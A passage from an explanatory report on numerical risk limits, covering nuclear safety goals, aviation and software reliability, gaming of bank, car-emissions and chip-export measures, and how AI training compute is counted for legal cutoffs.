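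Early proposals differed enormously. General Atomics, a reactor company, offered two versions of a limit on accidents with a probability of one in 10,000 per year. One allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1. The NRC held workshops, published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years, and adopted its final policy in 1986. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, gives the two numerical objectives:

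- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance for new types of reactor translates these limits into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The 0.1% was a judgment about what people living nearby would accept. The NRC thought it low enough that they would have no special concern, and added that a plant above it would not necessarily pose a significant risk. Unlike Mantel and Bryan's figure, the 0.1% came with an explanation that people could dispute, and it was defined relative to death rates that statisticians already knew.

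Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to find out whether a plant meets the goals. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of something that could go wrong, its likelihood and its consequences. Analysts try to list all the important triplets for a plant. They start with an event such as the loss of power from the grid, work out which safety systems would then have to fail for the core to be damaged, and multiply the probabilities.

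Suppose the grid fails once in 20 years, each of two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of four. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/4 = 1 in 200,000 per year.

The analysts add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the core damage frequency. They then estimate how often the containment building would also fail, how much radioactive material would escape, and how many people it would kill, given the local weather and population.

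The inputs to this calculation may be wrong. If a flood or a bad batch of fuel disables both generators one time in 500, the frequency in the example rises sixfold, to about 1 in 33,000 per year. An analyst who did not think of the flood would miss this increase. The later stages are harder to estimate, because engineers have seen very few melted cores. The NRC's expert advisory committee wrote in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". The goals leave out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk. The commissioners also agreed that how well people run a plant is vital to its safety but hard to quantify.

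The figure for core damage became so important because analysts can compare a plant with it after the first stage of the calculation, before they have to guess the wind direction. The trial version of the policy included a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The final version dropped it, but in 1990 the commissioners endorsed the same figure as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

At the same time, the commissioners refused to make any of these numbers a licensing requirement. A sample of assessments suggested that plants did better than the health goals, but the commissioners considered the uncertainties too large for a pass-or-fail test. A plant gets its licence by meeting ordinary regulations on equipment, design and procedures. The goals help the NRC decide whether those regulations are strict enough for plants in general.

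Travers (2001), the head of the NRC's staff, wrote in the memo *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the safety goal policy was not a regulation but had influenced several regulatory actions, mainly the guidelines for "backfits", the improvements that the agency orders at existing plants. Unless a backfit is needed for adequate protection, the NRC can order it only if it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Under the guidelines, a change that reduces the core damage frequency by at least one in 10,000 per year is clearly substantial. The staff also used one in 10,000 per year as a benchmark for changes that plant owners proposed. If a plant's estimated frequency was above that, they expected its owner to propose only changes that would not raise it.

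The NRC's 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it did not define a large release. The staff first suggested any release that could kill someone off the site, and the commissioners asked for a definition that did not depend on the site. By 1993 the staff had concluded that, at one in a million, any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent. The NRC stopped trying to define the term that June.

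The staff found the replacement by working in the other direction. They described a release that occurs before people nearby can effectively evacuate, then used existing risk assessments to estimate how rare it had to be to meet the goal for prompt deaths, which was about one in 100,000 per year. The agency has used this figure to review changes at plants, according to NRC's history, but it has never amended the 1986 statement.

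The NRC's safety goals are open to several objections. The NRC found some past decisions generally consistent with the trial version, but that finding depended on how its staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. The goals also count only deaths. If a whole region evacuates in time, an accident might kill few people and still be a disaster. NRC (1998) acknowledged that such societal effects can be major, citing Chernobyl as evidence. In 2000 the staff advised against a numerical goal for land contamination, partly because their tools for estimating it were too weak.

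The advisory committee's modest defence was that staff and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and risk assessments than without them. That seems right to the extent that each engineer would otherwise have applied their own idea of acceptable risk. The defence requires only that the estimates be better than nothing at showing which problems matter most, even if they are inaccurate.

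### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the strictest of the three numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American limit, under which failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

The usual derivation starts from a rate measured in accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They guessed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of that rate, which comes to one per billion hours.

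Manufacturers can estimate compliance for physical parts much as nuclear engineers do, because pumps and valves wear out often enough to count the failures. If each of two independent units fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. A manufacturer can therefore use data on fairly common events to support an estimate of a tiny probability, provided that the units are independent. The Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives acceptable ways to show compliance and allows for others.

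This method does not suit software, which does not wear out. Software fails when a particular combination of inputs exposes a mistake that was there from the start, and a second copy of the program contains the same mistake. Engineers often test a bridge or a wing by overloading it, but programs have no general equivalent, because a program may handle a million difficult inputs and fail on an ordinary one. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the aviation limit excluded software faults.

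They did not think the number itself was meaningless. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the standard is not excessive, but it is difficult to show that a program meets it.

The most direct evidence would be a long test with no failures. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

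P(no failures) = e^(−λt).

A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/t.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in t hours can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/t per hour. Supporting a rate of one in a billion per hour therefore takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years for a single machine running continuously.

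| Failure rate to be supported | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test would mean starting again or accepting a weaker claim. In 1993, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers should expect to run the software for 10 billion hours before seeing one failure, which would take about 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000.

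Littlewood and Strigini got much the same answer with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. After such a test, an observer could believe the program would last a million hours only if they had more or less believed it beforehand.

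One way to try to get round the problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. But testers tend to find the bugs that cause failures most often first, so each further gain takes longer. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached by that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

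Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If their failures were independent, three mediocre programs could together form a highly reliable system. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli showed that the independence assumption could be badly wrong without tests revealing it. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

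A third approach is to rely on a development method with a good record. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even after ten successes in ten projects, an observer who began neutral would still put the chance of failure on the next project at one in twelve.

The aviation industry's software standard set no failure probability for software. Its drafters had looked for a numerical requirement and concluded that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed", so they gave guidance on good development practice and documentation instead. In Littlewood and Strigini's caustic summary, a very low failure probability is required, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They also objected that if the one-in-a-billion limit came from an analysis of the risk to the whole aircraft, it should cover every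 cause of failure, including bad design.

The standard's defenders can reasonably reply that it is better to omit a number than to invent one. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Even so, good practice is weak evidence about a particular program. As the National Academies put it, an organisation with the best process "can produce seriously flawed software". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

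Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the dispute in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, about twenty years after their original paper. Some engineers they respected still thought that probabilities for design faults encouraged self-delusion, while others had cited the pair's arguments to justify the existing standard. They still argued that anyone who claims one set of practices is safer than another is already making a claim about probability. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but when a test runs for millions of hours, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

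### Why some of the numbers were useful anyway

None of the three agencies could confirm its limit directly, but the nuclear and aviation numbers were more useful than the cancer number, partly because the people using them had better information about smaller parts of the problem.

Shared methods made risk estimates much easier to compare. In the generator example, the analyst who overlooked the flood would get the wrong frequency for the plant, but could still learn that a more reliable generator reduces that frequency. The same error affects the estimates before and after the change, so it partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The NRC's backfit guidelines depend on such differences. Waste-site assessments varied so much in quality that "one in a million" at one site could not safely be compared with the same figure at another.

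Operating records provide a rough check on the total. If a fleet of 100 reactors ran for 40 years without core damage, its 4,000 reactor-years would support, by the rule of three, a rate below about one in 1,300 per year. That is not enough to confirm a rate of one in 10,000. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, the fleet should have had about four accidents, so a serious underestimate would probably show up. Aircraft fly far more hours, but even the 1,000-aircraft fleet would accumulate only about 100 million in 30 years, a thirtieth of what is needed to check the billion-hour limit. Records are almost no help for chemicals, because about one person in three develops cancer anyway. In a population of a million, one extra case would be undetectable among more than 300,000 others.

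Firms that measure their own risk have an interest in passing, so it matters that an outside regulator can question the assumptions behind an estimate and compare them with those for other plants or aircraft. The NRC could do this, which is one reason its numbers could be useful without being binding. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that risk thresholds in AI inform decisions without determining them.

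The better rules also included explicit margins for error. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These limits differ by a factor of 100, so a moderately wrong estimate is unlikely to move a plant straight from one category to the other. The NRC's advisory committee supported a different kind of margin, in which no single problem should use up more than about a tenth of any numerical objective.

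British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow an assessment to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it was needed), however good the software appeared. A designer who wanted a safer plant had to add a separate safety system. Requirements for complete protection systems nevertheless kept rising. Sizewell B, a British reactor designed in the 1980s, needed a system that would fail at most once in 10 million demands. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the requirement for a proposed successor was one failure in a billion demands, and methods for checking such claims had not kept up.

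## What happens when regulated firms measure themselves?

The NRC could question a nuclear plant owner's risk estimate, and it never made a licence depend on it. But banks, carmakers and chip companies have faced binding limits, and they either took the measurements themselves or designed their products with a published test in mind.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy may track what it represents quite closely while nothing depends on it. Once it has consequences, firms look for the cheapest way to change the proxy, which may leave what it represents unchanged.

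Experts who use different methods get different answers even when they have no stake in the result. This honest variation can make numbers misleading, but it has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. Designing a product to the test is a response to the target, though a firm can do it openly and within the rules. Only cheating requires bad faith, because it means falsifying the measurement or making a product behave differently when someone tests it.

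### Banks' models of their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money from its shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses before its creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, sets minimum capital in proportion to assets, with risky assets counting for more:

capital ratio = regulatory capital / risk-weighted assets

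The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gives a minimum of 6% of risk-weighted assets for Tier 1 capital, the main category. Most banks multiply each asset by a risk weight that supervisors set. With permission, large banks may instead use their own models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans with an average standard weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are €50 billion, so under a 6% minimum it needs €3 billion of capital. If its own model produces an average weight of 30%, it needs only €1.8 billion for the same loans. Regulators had a good reason to allow this, because banks know a good deal about their borrowers, and a standard weight doesn't lower a bank's capital requirement when it chooses the safer ones in a category. But the Basel Committee acknowledges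 that banks also have an incentive to minimise the weights.

At the height of the 2008 financial crisis, many people "lost faith" in the ratios that banks reported, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). The ratios were hard to compare because a bank with low risk weights might simply have safe assets. So in 2012 and 2013 the Committee gave different banks the same imaginary portfolios and asked each for its results.

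Fifteen banks took part in the first exercise on trading portfolios, and the highest and lowest results were far apart. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of this spread to multipliers that national supervisors applied to the banks' results.

In an exercise on loans, 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) calculates that these differences could move an outlier's capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Most banks were closer together, and most of the variation in their actual risk weights reflected differences in what they owned. The banks may have disagreed partly because the kind of borrowers in the exercise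 rarely default, which left them with little data.

In the second, more realistic trading exercise, seventeen banks ran their models on 35 portfolios, and supervisors visited six banks to find out why the results differed. For the largest combined portfolio, the capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). The standard deviation was 26% of the average. Applying the same multiplier to every bank left the range unchanged.

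One of the main measures was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. To estimate it, a bank calculates what the portfolio would have gained or lost under past market conditions, so a bank that uses only a calm recent year will get a lower figure than one whose data include a crash. When the supervisors imposed the same data period and two other common assumptions, the spread in the banks' value-at-risk figures fell by about a third. The rest of the spread came from differences in the gains and losses that the banks had calculated for identical holdings.

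No real capital depended on the imaginary portfolios, so banks had little to gain from a low result, and much of the spread was probably honest variation. But regulators had approved these models for real use, and a bank may have preferred its model partly because it gave low results. Suppose a bank has five defensible models whose results scatter independently around the right answer in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 26%. The lowest of the five results will on average be 1.16 standard deviations below the right answer. A bank that always picks the lowest will therefore understate its requirement by about 30% (1.16 × 26%), even though each model is unbiased and every calculation is correct.

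The Committee's 2017 reforms limited how much a bank could gain from its model without removing all the variation, because banks that all used the same model could make the financial system less stable. Under the "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard weights. The bank in the example would have to count at least €36.25 billion instead of €30 billion, so it would need about €2.2 billion of capital. The reforms also barred internal models for risks where they had proved unreliable, such as losses from fraud and failed systems. A separate minimum, the leverage ratio, requires Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's unweighted exposures.

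A floor works only if firms cannot influence it. In the second trading exercise, ten banks ran their models on complex credit portfolios, for which the rules already included a floor. The floor varied more between banks than the model results it was meant to constrain, because the banks calculated it from their own estimates of default and loss. The output floor avoids this problem by using weights that supervisors set. But it doesn't make the models more accurate, and a bank whose loans really are very safe must hold more capital than its risk warrants.

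American regulators have proposed going further. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, a federal banking agency, describes a plan for the largest banks to stop using the "advanced approaches", which rely on internal models for credit and operational risk. They could still model market risk, with a standard method as a fallback. According to the consultancy Forvis Mazars, the agencies' reasons include scarce data, subjective estimates of extreme losses and unwarranted differences between banks. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

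Banks can also influence a measurement if they know when it will be taken. The largest American banks must hold extra capital based on their importance to the financial system, and regulators have assessed several indicators of that importance only at year-end. A bank can shrink the relevant positions in December and rebuild them in January. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) describes a proposal to use daily or monthly averages instead. Under the proposal, the extra requirement would also change in steps of 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.5, so a bank would gain less by finishing just below a cutoff.

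### Cars that did better in the laboratory

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. Unlike the banks, carmakers all had to follow the same procedure, which until 2017 was the New European Driving Cycle, about 20 minutes of gentle driving on rollers. Engineers could lawfully improve the result in ways that made less difference on the road. For example, the car stood still for almost a quarter of the test, so a system that switched off the engine whenever the car stopped saved more fuel in the test than in mostly motorway driving.

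*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared cars' official emissions with their fuel use on the road. The report, written for the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), used data from a German website where drivers log their fuel and from meters in about 8 million cars. The table shows how far road emissions exceeded the official values for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids.

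| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | About 37% |
| 2021–2023 | New | Drivers' logs | 11–12% |
| 2021–2023 | New | On-board meters | 18–19% |

The old procedure barely changed between 2001 and 2016 while its gap grew, as Goodhart's law would predict. In 2017, regulators began replacing it with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which is longer and more demanding. The gap shrank sharply and then started to grow again. Its size depends on the method, since the drivers' logs and the meters produce different figures for the same years. An earlier estimate from the same website put the gap for 2022 at 14.1% (ICCT, 2024).

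The gap between official and real emissions made the policy look much more effective. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission vehicles, the official figure fell by 16% and the estimated real figure by only 1%.

Plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the mains, did much worse. Their official value depends on the share of distance that people are assumed to drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running and none on its battery. If the formula assumes 80% electric driving, the official value is 30 grams. If owners rarely charge the car and drive only 20% of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 grams, four times the official value. In 2023 the average plug-in hybrid emitted about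 five times its official value. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the environmental campaign group T&E, reports a larger multiple from newer EU data. A carmaker benefits from the formula without having to deceive anyone, whether or not its customers charge their cars.

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. The software recognised a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, and reduced them in ordinary driving. The legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls outside the test is a "defeat device". About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The scandal concerned nitrogen oxides,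 so it does not explain the gap in carbon dioxide, which can arise without a defeat device.

A better laboratory test might not have exposed the software, which could have been programmed to recognise that test too. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The ICCT had commissioned the work, and the researchers were not looking for fraud.

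From September 2017 the EU required new types of car to pass an on-road test for nitrogen oxides before approval. A tester drives for about 90 minutes or more through towns, countryside and motorways, so software can no longer switch off the emission controls simply because the car is outdoors. The EU at first allowed diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, then 1.43 times, and 1.1 times for new types from 2023. Part of this allowance was a guard band in the manufacturer's favour, to cover errors in the portable instruments. Diesels that passed the on-road test emitted far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary use than those approved just before the test was required.

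The EU still uses laboratory tests to apply its carbon dioxide limits for cars, but it can now check the results. New cars have needed on-board fuel meters since 2021, and the European Environment Agency says the European Commission must use their data to monitor whether laboratory values remain representative of real driving. National authorities must also test cars already in use to verify the official figures, according to the Commission. The EU is updating its assumption about plug-in hybrids, and the law asks the Commission to consider adjusting each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap between laboratory values and real driving grows.

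### Chips just under the limit

American export controls had a different problem. Officials could calculate a computer's theoretical speed from its specifications, which left little room to argue about whether it was over the limit. But hardware improved so quickly that a limit meant for supercomputers soon covered ordinary office machines.

In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers capable of more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The government raised the limit repeatedly, and by 2002 it was 190,000 million, about 27 times the 1996 figure. The limit applied to each machine, so buyers could still link many permitted computers into one powerful system. In 2006 officials replaced the measure with one that focused on the arithmetic used in scientific computing and gave more weight to specialised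 processors, but they had to raise the new limit several times too. Cutoffs on the compute used to train AI models become outdated in a similar way.

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

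Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a slower link. It did the same with its next chip, the much faster H100.

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Position when introduced in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Predated the 2022 limits, which it reached |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
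| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the 2023 processing limits |

The H800's processing score was more than three times the level at which restrictions applied, yet the chip was still legal. In October 2023 the government dropped link speed as a criterion and tightened the rules, basing them on the processing score and "performance density", the score divided by the area of the chip. Depending on its density, a chip with a score of 2,400 or even 1,600 could now need a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. It was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but could move data in and out of its memory faster, which often matters most when a trained model is generating text.

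Nvidia did not misreport these chips, and it openly said that the A800 met the government's test. The rule defined which products companies could sell, and Nvidia made one that qualified. Whether this defeated the rule's purpose depends on what officials wanted. If they mainly wanted to make it harder to train large models, the H20's weak arithmetic was a real concession. If they wanted to limit China's use of AI in general, their rule omitted a relevant measure, memory speed.

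In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. It began allowing sales again that summer. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with processing scores below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions. The new range includes Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing score as the H800. The looser rule reflected a change in trade policy more than any discovery about measuring chips.

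### Matching the remedy to the problem

Banks had too much freedom over the method, while carmakers had so little that they knew exactly what to design for. Regulators can reduce honest variation by prescribing more of the method, as the Basel Committee did, but this also makes it easier for firms to predict what to design for. When no method is clearly right, a floor that firms cannot influence is a reasonable compromise, because it limits how much a firm can gain by choosing a favourable method and doesn't require anyone to prove bad faith.

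When firms design products to pass a test, regulators can't easily stop them by rewriting the test. Officials took a year to close the gap in the 2022 chip rules, and Nvidia needed much less time to design around the new ones. Measuring products in ordinary use makes this harder, because a carmaker that wants a lower reading on a fuel meter generally has to make a car that burns less fuel. An average over a year is also harder to manipulate than a single reading in December.

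To deter cheating, regulators need tests that the firm does not control and cannot easily recognise, and penalties large enough to matter. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion to settle the American government's criminal charges and civil claims.

All of these remedies require something that an outsider can measure or set. Fuel consumption has an agreed definition, and supervisors can set a standard risk weight. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure whether the rate of AI progress has doubled. If a regulator prescribed an index, AI companies could design for it, and outsiders would have no independent measurement to show the gap between the index and actual progress.

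## Can training compute be counted well enough for a legal cutoff?

Training compute is easier for outsiders to check than the rate of AI progress. Training a model takes a definite number of operations on physical chips, somebody pays for them, and a cloud company that rents out the chips has its own records. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set legal cutoffs for training compute at powers of ten.

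### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the strongest case for using compute. A regulator who wants to examine powerful models before release needs to know which ones will be powerful, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Developers do know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to plan and pay for it in advance.

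Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Researchers have found that language models get steadily better at predicting text as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a cutoff will usually get a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high cutoff exempts small firms.

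Like the Frontier Model Forum, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. Results from tests of ability would track danger better, as would effective compute, which adjusts for improvements in algorithms, but both are harder to measure. Developers of models above the cutoff would have to notify the regulator and examine those models closely, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. A fair amount of error is acceptable in a first filter, since the developer of a harmless model that it catches would only have to do some testing and paperwork.

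### The cutoffs and their legal effects

| Measure | Cutoff in operations | Main effects of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
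| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notify the federal government and share the results of safety tests; President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 |

California's law took effect in January 2026 and counts a developer as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

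The EU's AI Act asks whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations does, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how, for example with benchmark results. The developer must prove its case and meet all the duties in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff if it is just as capable or influential. This system is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, although the duties apply before anyone has examined the model.

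The choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations as a cutoff has little scientific basis. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, call the 10^26 threshold in the American order arbitrary. They list outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5, which put both models above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American one.

The Commission's guidelines add a lower cutoff of 10^23 for counting as a general-purpose model at all, a status that brings lighter duties such as documentation. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold after removing academic and non-profit research models from its list of typical examples. The eight remaining models, which have 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, still range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 in training compute.

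### Counting the operations for one model

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. For a standard language model this gives

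training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is 10% below the European line. But developers go on training a model after this first stage, called pre-training, to make it follow instructions or reason better. If later training adds 20%, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, or 8% above the line.

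Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later training was usually about 1% of the total, so leaving it out would make little difference. This was reasonable in 2024 but soon became outdated. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by outside experts, cite an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They say they would probably not have foreseen the change a year earlier.

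A developer can also count from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves, typically between 20% and 60%. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If 4,000 of them run for 66 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, the same as in the first calculation. At 45% they would perform slightly more than 10^25, so a small error in the utilisation figure could put the model on the wrong side of the 10^25 cutoff.

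### What belongs in the count?

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly changes its parameters. The 20% of later training in the example therefore counts. Other items are harder to classify.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning takes about 6. If the model learns from only one answer in 16, it uses 32 operations per parameter on writing for every 6 on learning, so a developer who counted only the learning would report 16% of the total. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It used about 54 trillion operations to choose each practice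 move and 0.1 trillion to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues, who would count both.

The Commission's annex on counting never mentions reinforcement learning by name. Its general rule presumably covers the compute a model uses to write answers during this training, but the annex exempts the compute used to train any separate "reward model" that scores them. California's law names reinforcement learning but does not specify which of its steps count.

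Synthetic data is text that another model has written for use in training. If the data is private, the Commission wants developers to count the operations used to generate it, including any samples they discarded. Suppose that 1 trillion of the example's 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, and that the developer selected them as the best of 10 trillion written by another model of the same size. Generating all 10 trillion took 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 operations, which raises the total for pre-training and data from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. But developers need not count the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer just over the threshold could apparently get back under it by publishing its data. Erben and colleagues had advised leaving out reusable synthetic data altogether, though they noted that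 the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model. The Commission exempts the compute used to train the parent. If the example model had learned from a parent trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, none of those operations would count, even though they might account for much of the smaller model's ability. The exemption is hard to avoid because nobody knows how to work out what share of the parent's compute benefited the smaller model.

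The Commission also exempts compute used on failed experiments, because they help only through what the staff learn from them. That seems right, since two identical models should get the same count however much compute their developers used for research. By the same logic, compute used to generate discarded synthetic samples should not count either, but the Commission includes it because the developer had to generate all the samples to find the best ones.

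Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles their speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues support this, observing that a 32-bit model is only marginally better than a 16-bit model trained with the same number of operations. The format still matters for the hardware method, because a developer who used a chip's 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would count about twice as many operations as the chip performed.

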